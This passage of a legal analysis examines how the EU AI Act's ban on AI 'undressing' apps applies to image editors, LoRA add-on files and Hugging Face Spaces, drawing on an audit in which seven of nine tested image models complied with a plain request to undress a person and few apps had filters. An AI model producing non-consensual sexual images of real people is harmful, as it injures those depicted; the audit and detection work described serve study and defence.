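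If the app sends its requests to an inference company, the ban applies to that company only if its API counts as providing a system rather than only a model. In that case, the company is the provider of a general image system and needs adequate safeguards of its own. Who must mark AI-generated pictures depends on the same unsettled question, but the possible fines for breaking the ban are more than twice as high.

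If the company publishes the app on a platform that hosts community apps, the company remains the provider, and the platform may at most be a distributor. The ban covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. It does not mention making a system available after its first release, which is what a distributor does. A platform in that position would not itself break Article 5, contrary to Stanciuc's statement that the ban applies at every level of the chain.

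A national authority could still order the platform to take the app down, and a notice under the DSA now has a firmer basis. When Transformer's journalists reported deepfake models to Hugging Face in 2025, it was unclear whether any law prohibited the files. A complete undressing app now breaches the AI Act, so it is very probably illegal content. A platform that received the app's exact address and left the app online would risk losing its protection from liability.

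### A general image editor behind a website

A photo company in Lisbon runs a website where customers upload a picture and describe the change they want, such as a different sky. The company licenses the model from a developer and has no access to the weights. It never advertises nude pictures, so whether the ban applies depends on its safeguards.

An authority would probably begin by testing the editor. If ordinary requests repeatedly turned test photographs into nudes, the outcome would be reproducible, and after the Grok affair the company could hardly call it unforeseeable. If a tester succeeded only once, after hours of trying unusual prompts, the case against the company would be much weaker.

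The authority would then examine what the company had done to prevent the result. The company cannot retrain the model, but it controls the website, so it can check requests, scan pictures before showing them, suspend accounts and provide a button for reporting abuse. Because the standard follows the state of the art, a filter that is adequate in 2026 may not be two years later. A good filter at launch would not excuse the company if it then ignored reports that customers were bypassing it.

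The same reasoning applies to a demo widget on a model's page that lets visitors edit photographs. If Hugging Face is the provider of a widget that runs on its own servers, it keeps effective control through a platform and can apply the same safeguards as the Lisbon company. The model's owner, who only uploaded the weights, cannot filter what visitors type or what the widget returns.

### Downloadable weights with no interface

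Suppose an anonymous user uploads a LoRA, a small add-on file, that makes an existing image generator remove people's clothes. The repository contains only this file, and its page states the purpose. The uploader may still be outside the ban, because Article 5 prohibits certain AI *systems*, and a model without further components is not one. A LoRA is even further from being a system than an ordinary model is, because it cannot produce anything without the generator it adapts.

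An authority could argue from Recital 12 that lawmakers meant the ban to cover model weights alone, but the references it would rely on don't show this. The recital refers to open-source releases, which can contain a complete program. It also lists data cleaning and refusal training, which usually fall to a model's developer, but a system's provider may have trained its own model. The authority could add that free programs let people use a downloaded LoRA within minutes. Even so, a court would hesitate to extend a prohibition with such heavy fines beyond its wording.

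The ban applies once someone combines the file with an image generator and an interface and offers the result to others. Today it would clearly cover the 2019 app DeepNude, but perhaps not the copies of its model that people posted without the interface.

LoRAs also create a difficulty for developers of complete image programs that accept add-on files, because the Act does not settle whether loading an undressing LoRA is a significant technical modification. Loading one takes little effort, which suggests that it is not, but it changes what the model can do, which suggests that it is. If it is not significant, the developer may have to guard against add-ons that other people make, for example by checking every finished picture.

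### Penalties and enforcement

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These are the highest fines in the Act. As with Article 50, the maximum for small and medium-sized firms is the lower of the two amounts. An undressing site with an annual turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000 under the AI Act. If the conduct is also a crime, member states must respect the rule against punishing someone twice for the same offence.

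National authorities would normally supervise the undressing app and the Lisbon editor, which both use models from other developers. The AI Office would supervise Grok on X, because the chatbot is part of a platform that the Commission has designated as very large. Under Recital 32, assessment of such a system starts with the platform's risk assessments and audits under the DSA, but the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office must reply within four months if a national authority asks it to act on a system that only the AI Office supervises.

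Individuals and organisations can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked how they had assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and what they were doing to stop people downloading illegal apps.

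The Commission sent these requests under the DSA, not the AI Act. This fits the view that a service that only helps people find an app is not the app's provider. The requests are not findings that the companies broke the law. The Commission also published draft guidelines on the ban and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027.

The first evidence about compliance is discouraging. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading undressing sites were still online on the afternoon of 2 December. The only one that appeared to have closed was governed by Estonian law. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, including over six million from the EU. The figures come from research that Green members of the European Parliament commissioned from the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation.

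Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member and herself a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". The check on the first day shows that most of these operators had not complied voluntarily, despite more than four months' notice. It cannot show that enforcement has failed, since authorities need time to investigate.

### Is the ban too narrow?

Two months before the ban took effect, *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) argued that the ban should also cover "gateway" sites and the misuse of open-weight models. A gateway site shows a named person's biography or portrait beside a link to an undressing app. The site does not need to contain an AI system, so its owner can send visitors to a banned app without being the app's provider.

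The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. This broad count includes eight members, all women, who appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online, and 22 who appeared on gateway sites. Many of the other results were search entries for content that had disappeared or may never have existed. The study is therefore better evidence of how widely these sites use politicians' names than of how many politicians appear in fake sexual images.

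Shultz and colleagues also doubt that bans on tools or images work well by themselves, because many operators are anonymous or based outside the EU. The AI Act covers foreign providers that offer systems in the Union, but authorities cannot easily fine a company they cannot identify. The researchers therefore want app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars to be required to check whom they serve. They note that the United States and the United Kingdom require platforms to remove non-consensual sexual images within 48 hours, while the EU sets no fixed deadline.

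According to Recital 14, lawmakers kept the ban narrow to respect freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. They limited it to realistic material about identifiable people and required only reasonable safeguards from general systems. A ban on all weights that could produce such images would affect most capable image models, including those used in medicine, art and advertising.

That reply is convincing for general models but much less so for a file whose only purpose is to undress people. Lawmakers could extend the intended-purpose rule to models and add-on files without making general image models illegal. Authorities could then pursue the uploader, and a precise complaint would give a platform such as Hugging Face a clear legal reason to remove the file.

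A duty on hosts to check files in advance would be harder to reconcile with the DSA's rule against general monitoring. A narrower duty, such as checking files whose names or descriptions advertise undressing, might avoid that conflict, but uploaders could evade it by using neutral wording.

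## Community apps on the platform's servers: the 2026 audit of Hugging Face Spaces

A Space is an app that a user builds and Hugging Face hosts. It normally combines a model with an interface, which makes it an AI system, so the ban on systems that make sexual images without consent can apply to it. The user who builds the app is usually its provider. Hugging Face is probably neither the provider nor the deployer of other people's Spaces, although it supplies the machines, ranks the apps and can switch them off. It may be a distributor. It also risks losing its protection under the DSA if it learns that a particular app is illegal and leaves it running.

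The most detailed evidence about these apps comes from *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study for the European non-profit AI Forensics. Hugging Face hosted about 1.5 million Spaces at the time. Bouchaud and Semenzin reviewed the code of popular Spaces, tested the models behind leading image editors and recorded what visitors asked such apps to do.

### Safeguards in the apps' code

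On 25 June 2026, the researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 generative tasks. They then had a language model, GLM-5.2, read the source code of the Spaces that produce images or video and look for any checks on user inputs or app outputs. Only 3% of these apps had code to check their outputs, and none checked prompts or uploaded pictures.

The review covered nearly 500 Spaces, according to a letter that Senator Maggie Hassan sent to Hugging Face as a member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). Of that total, 3% is about 15 apps. Most of them used a checker that comes with the image generator Stable Diffusion. If the checker finds explicit content in a finished picture, the app withholds the picture and invites the visitor to try another idea.

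The 3% figure does not cover every safeguard, because the review could not detect a filter on another company's server that an app calls, or a model's training to refuse certain requests. The language model may also have misread some of the code, and the study gives no error rate for this step. Still, the reviewed apps were among the most popular on the site, and adding the ready-made checker takes little work. The result is good evidence that most authors had not added a filter of their own.

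### The test of nine models

A missing filter matters less if the model behind the app cannot make sexual images, so the researchers identified the models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face's default ranking placed first. They gave each model the same short, plain request to undress a person in an AI-generated picture, without trying to get around safeguards. Seven of the nine models complied. By contrast, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT have measures against such requests, according to Europa Press' *Hugging Face apenas frena los 'deepfakes' que desnudan a mujeres y menores* (2026).

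Hassan's letter and TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Deepfake Tests Raise New Risks for AI Procurement* (2026) both say the study tested nine Spaces, but Bouchaud and Semenzin write that they prompted the models. The difference matters under the AI Act because the ban applies to the whole system, and a Space's author can add a filter that the model lacks. The code review found so few filters that most of the apps would probably have complied with the prompts too, but the study does not show this for each app.

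The audit shows that a visitor with no technical skill could have used most of the leading models to undress people in pictures. Nine models are too few to estimate how many of the platform's image editors can do this, and TechRepublic notes that the study does not show that every model on Hugging Face is unsafe.

### A week of visitors' requests

To find out what people use these apps for, the researchers published their own image-editing Spaces and saved what visitors submitted. The apps never produced a picture, only an error message. The researchers did not advertise the apps for sexual use and told visitors not to submit personal information or pictures they had no rights to.

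In one week, the apps received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, classified them, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. The numbers in the last column follow from the study's percentages:

| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Undressing or otherwise sexualising the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
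| Sexual and aimed at a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Involving a recognisable person, such as a celebrity | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

About 95% of the people whom visitors wanted to undress or sexualise were women. Few requests involved recognisable people, so a filter for famous names would have stopped hardly any of them.

The figures count requests, not people. To protect visitors' privacy, the researchers did not record accounts or IP addresses, so they could not tell whether one person had sent 50 variations after repeated error messages. They consider 73% a lower bound because their apps were not openly sexual. That lower bound is plausible for image editors that advertise sexual use, but an app for restoring old family photographs might well receive a smaller share.

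Not every request in the second row was for material the ban covers. Some visitors wanted sexualised poses in which the person stayed dressed, and the researchers could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people. Even so, no developer of a public image editor could now plausibly call such requests unforeseeable.

### How the company and public authorities responded

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. The researchers sent the company their findings before publishing the study on 28 July, and included some of its feedback.

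According to press reports cited in Hassan's letter, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. It also reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Paul Bouchaud, the lead researcher, disagreed. According to Europa Press, he said that the platform had no safeguards of its own, that most developers chose not to add any, and that Hugging Face could easily filter the apps' inputs and outputs.

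Bouchaud and Semenzin draw no legal conclusions and do not accuse Hugging Face or any author of breaking the law. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, quickly referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the French police service for reports of illegal online content.

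On 30 July, the Commission said it was examining the findings and pointed to the DSA and to AI Act provisions that would take effect on 2 August (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*). The rules that began to apply in August included the transparency duties, but the ban was still four months away. The Commission's DSA powers mainly concern very large platforms, so if Hugging Face is still too small to be one, a national authority would handle any DSA case.

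Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, on the same day. The senator asked how the company reviews Spaces before they become public, how many can make such images, how many it had removed and what had prevented it from filtering. Hassan also asked what part Hugging Face, the app's operator, the model's developer and any outside company each play in preventing misuse. Answers were due by 20 August, but neither the senator nor the company appears to have published a reply.

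Hugging Face was not among the four services that received the Commission's requests for information when the ban took effect on 2 December.

### Testing apps automatically

Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, describe a program that tests Spaces apps from outside for the ability to produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). They were responding to some critics of the study, who argued that a platform cannot moderate Spaces because users write the code and can make an app do almost anything. The program checks an app's output for sexual content. It also compares the face with the one in the original picture, because a sexual image of an invented person is not NCII.

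Of the 55 top-trending image-editing Spaces, 83% used Gradio, Hugging Face's interface kit. Gradio gives almost every app an interface that other software can call, so a testing program can send it pictures without a person clicking through the page. The researchers ran their program on Spaces in August and found several that could undress people in pictures. According to AI Forensics' project page for *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), such testing could substantially reduce the risk.

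Bouchaud and Faddoul acknowledge that their method has gaps. It depends on an arbitrary threshold for how similar two faces must be, and it can miss sexualised pictures without nudity. It also misses fake pictures of celebrities that an app makes without an uploaded photograph. They do not report how often the program wrongly flags or misses an app.

Testing an app occasionally is also different from filtering every request, so the program does not disprove what Hugging Face reportedly said about platform-wide filtering. But it shows that the company could instead test popular image editors, much as it already tests the models behind its router every six hours. It could repeat the test when an author changes the code, since its servers have to rebuild the app then anyway.

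### Is the author the provider?

Suppose someone in Ghent takes an open image-editing model, writes a short program around it and publishes the result as a free Space under a pseudonym. The author has developed an AI system by combining the model with an interface, although someone else trained the model. Because the app's web address contains the author's user name, the author appears to offer it under their own name. Using a pseudonym should not change the author's role, although it makes them harder to find.

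Placing an app on the market requires a commercial activity, and it is less certain that a hobbyist's app is part of one. An author who uses a Space to advertise a paid service would easily meet that requirement, but an author with nothing to sell might not.

An authority could argue instead that the hobbyist put the app into service, which does not expressly require a commercial activity. But putting an app into service means supplying it to a deployer or for one's own use, and people who try it at home are not deployers. Under a literal reading, a hobbyist whose app had only private visitors might therefore not be its provider, unless the hobbyist's own use was enough. The case for treating the hobbyist as a provider would be stronger if a designer used the app for work, because the designer would be a deployer.

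It would be strange for a free undressing app to escape the ban this way. A court might avoid this result by interpreting commercial activity broadly, for example because a commercial platform makes the app available to everyone. The difficulty is that the business belongs to Hugging Face, not to the app's author.

If another user duplicates the Ghent app, deletes its filter and publishes the new version, they have modified the system and offered it under their own name. Under the European Commission's example of a modified generative system, they would become its provider. A user who publishes an exact copy has developed nothing and may be just a distributor, and only if they act commercially.

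An authority that wants to pursue an anonymous author can use Article 10 of the DSA to order Hugging Face to hand over information about that user. The order can cover only information the company already has, which may be no more than an e-mail address. The author may also live outside the EU.

### What Hugging Face contributes

Hugging Face supplies the computing power for many Spaces, but running a program for somebody else is different from developing it. The definition of provider does not depend on who pays, and the author decides what the app does even when it runs on a free machine. Hugging Face does bear the cost of each picture in that case, which makes the app look more like part of its own service.

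The platform's ranking affects how many people find an app. The nine models in the study came from the Spaces that Hugging Face presented as most relevant. Ranking apps this way is a good reason to expect Hugging Face to take more care with those at the top of the list, but it does not make Hugging Face their developer.

Hugging Face can prevent harm by shutting down a Space, but that power does not make it the app's provider under the AI Act, just as being able to shut down a rented server does not make a cloud company the provider of the app running on it.

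The case against treating Hugging Face as the provider is stronger for Spaces than for the demo widget. Hugging Face wrote the widget's interface and adds it to model pages automatically, whereas a Space's author both writes the interface and publishes it. Hugging Face maintains Gradio, but Gradio is a general tool that each author uses to write a different program. Hugging Face would be the provider of a Space that its own staff built and published under the company's name.

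Hugging Face is probably not a deployer either, because the app's author decides what the app is for and the visitor decides which picture to make.

Hugging Face fits the role of distributor better, since it makes other people's complete AI systems available as part of its business. As a distributor, it would have no duty to add filters, though a national authority could order it to withdraw an unlawful app.

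Bouchaud objects to leaving the platform with so little responsibility. Hassan's letter quotes the argument that a lack of "the means or will to moderate" should not exempt Hugging Face from responsibility for predictable results. The letter also cites an academic article by Bao Kham Chau and George He, who argue that companies controlling the infrastructure for generative AI should take reasonable steps once they learn of harmful activity. These are good arguments for a duty to act on known harmful activity, but weaker ones for calling the platform a provider, which would also make it responsible for marking the output of every generative Space and telling visitors that they are dealing with AI.

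### Does the DSA protect a host from what its machines generate?

Article 6 of the DSA protects a service that stores "information provided by a recipient of the service". App authors and visitors are both recipients, so this wording covers an author's code and a visitor's photograph. It also covers posts that Bouchaud and Semenzin found on Hugging Face, in which users compared undressing services by price and by how well they preserved a person's face. The generated picture is harder to classify because nobody uploaded it.

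One reading is that the picture comes from the host, because a program on Hugging Face's machine computed it and the model added a body that was not in the photograph. Under the DSA's preamble, the liability exemption for hosts does not cover information that the service itself provides. The exemption is also for storage, and an app may return a picture without keeping it.

The opposite reading treats a Space like any other program on a rented server. Web hosts have long run customers' software that generates pages on request, without becoming the author of those pages. The preamble lists web hosting and cloud computing as examples of hosting. In a Space, the Space's author supplies the program, the visitor supplies the photograph and the request, and Hugging Face's machine follows their instructions automatically.

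The second reading is more convincing for an ordinary Space, though the law is unsettled. It is less convincing for a demo widget that runs on Hugging Face's own inference service, because there the company supplies the interface and chooses to run the model. The DSA could therefore protect Hugging Face from liability for a picture made in a Space but not for an identical picture made in a widget.

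A host must also remain neutral to keep the exemption. In the eBay case, the Court of Justice held that a marketplace can lose its protection if it takes an active role, for example by promoting particular offers. In a 2021 YouTube case, it accepted that automatic search and recommendations do not by themselves give a platform specific knowledge of illegal uploads. Hugging Face's default ranking resembles YouTube's recommendations. If its staff picked an undressing app for a list of featured Spaces, the situation would be closer to the eBay case.

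Even without the exemption, Hugging Face would be liable only if another law made it responsible for the picture. Bouchaud and Semenzin cite a 2024 EU directive on violence against women, which requires member states to criminalise certain sexual deepfakes if the person who makes them also makes them available to the public. A picture that an app returns to one visitor would not yet meet that condition. Making child sexual abuse material, however, can be a crime even if nobody shares it.

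The person in the picture might instead rely on data protection law. In *Russmedia* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a Romanian online marketplace could not use the hosting exemption to avoid its own data protection duties. The case concerned a false sexual advertisement that a user had posted, so it does not settle who is responsible for a picture that a Space generates.

### How the December ban applies

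The ban is easiest to apply to an author who built a Space to digitally undress people. If that author counts as the app's provider, they break the ban because of the app's purpose. Bouchaud and Semenzin report that a simple search for Spaces tagged as not safe for work returned such tools in July 2026.

The Ghent author built a general image editor, so the ban applies only if the app lacks adequate safeguards and ordinary users can repeatedly obtain the forbidden pictures. Both conditions appear in the study, where most of the models complied with a plain request and hardly any of the apps had a filter. If the Ghent app used one of the seven models that complied and its author had added no safeguards by 2 December, the author would have little defence beyond claiming not to be a provider. An author who used one of the two models that did not comply could argue that the model's own behaviour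 was a safeguard, though an authority would want more than one test.

As a distributor, Hugging Face would not itself break the ban by hosting either app, but it could lose the DSA exemption if it ignored a precise notice. For an app advertised for undressing people, the notice would only need to give the app's address. A notice about a general editor would also need evidence, such as a record of repeated tests, to make it apparent that the safeguards were inadequate.

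Hugging Face may already know about some of these apps. In July, it could probably have identified the Spaces the researchers started from, because they had used its own ranking on a stated date. Before the ban applied, whether those apps were illegal depended on other laws. Now, the company could hardly claim ignorance of a purpose-built undressing app that it had identified in the summer and left online. In 2025, it removed only some of the deepfake models that Transformer had reported. Responding the same way to a list of undressing apps would carry a greater legal risk today.

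Article 7 of the DSA reduces the risk that testing apps would expose Hugging Face to liability by giving it knowledge of illegal content. A host does not lose the liability exemption merely because it looks for such content on its own initiative and in good faith, but it must still act on what it finds.

The ban's critics had predicted that it would miss Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reported the argument that the tools "do not need to be apps at all". That criticism is fair for repositories that contain only model weights, but a working Space is an app, and the ban can cover it wherever its server is. Enforcing the ban could still be difficult, because the author who breaks it may be impossible to identify and Hugging Face, though easy to identify, is probably not the provider.

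Other users' copies of a removed Space stay online, but Hugging Face can search for them and switch them off, which it cannot do with downloaded weights.
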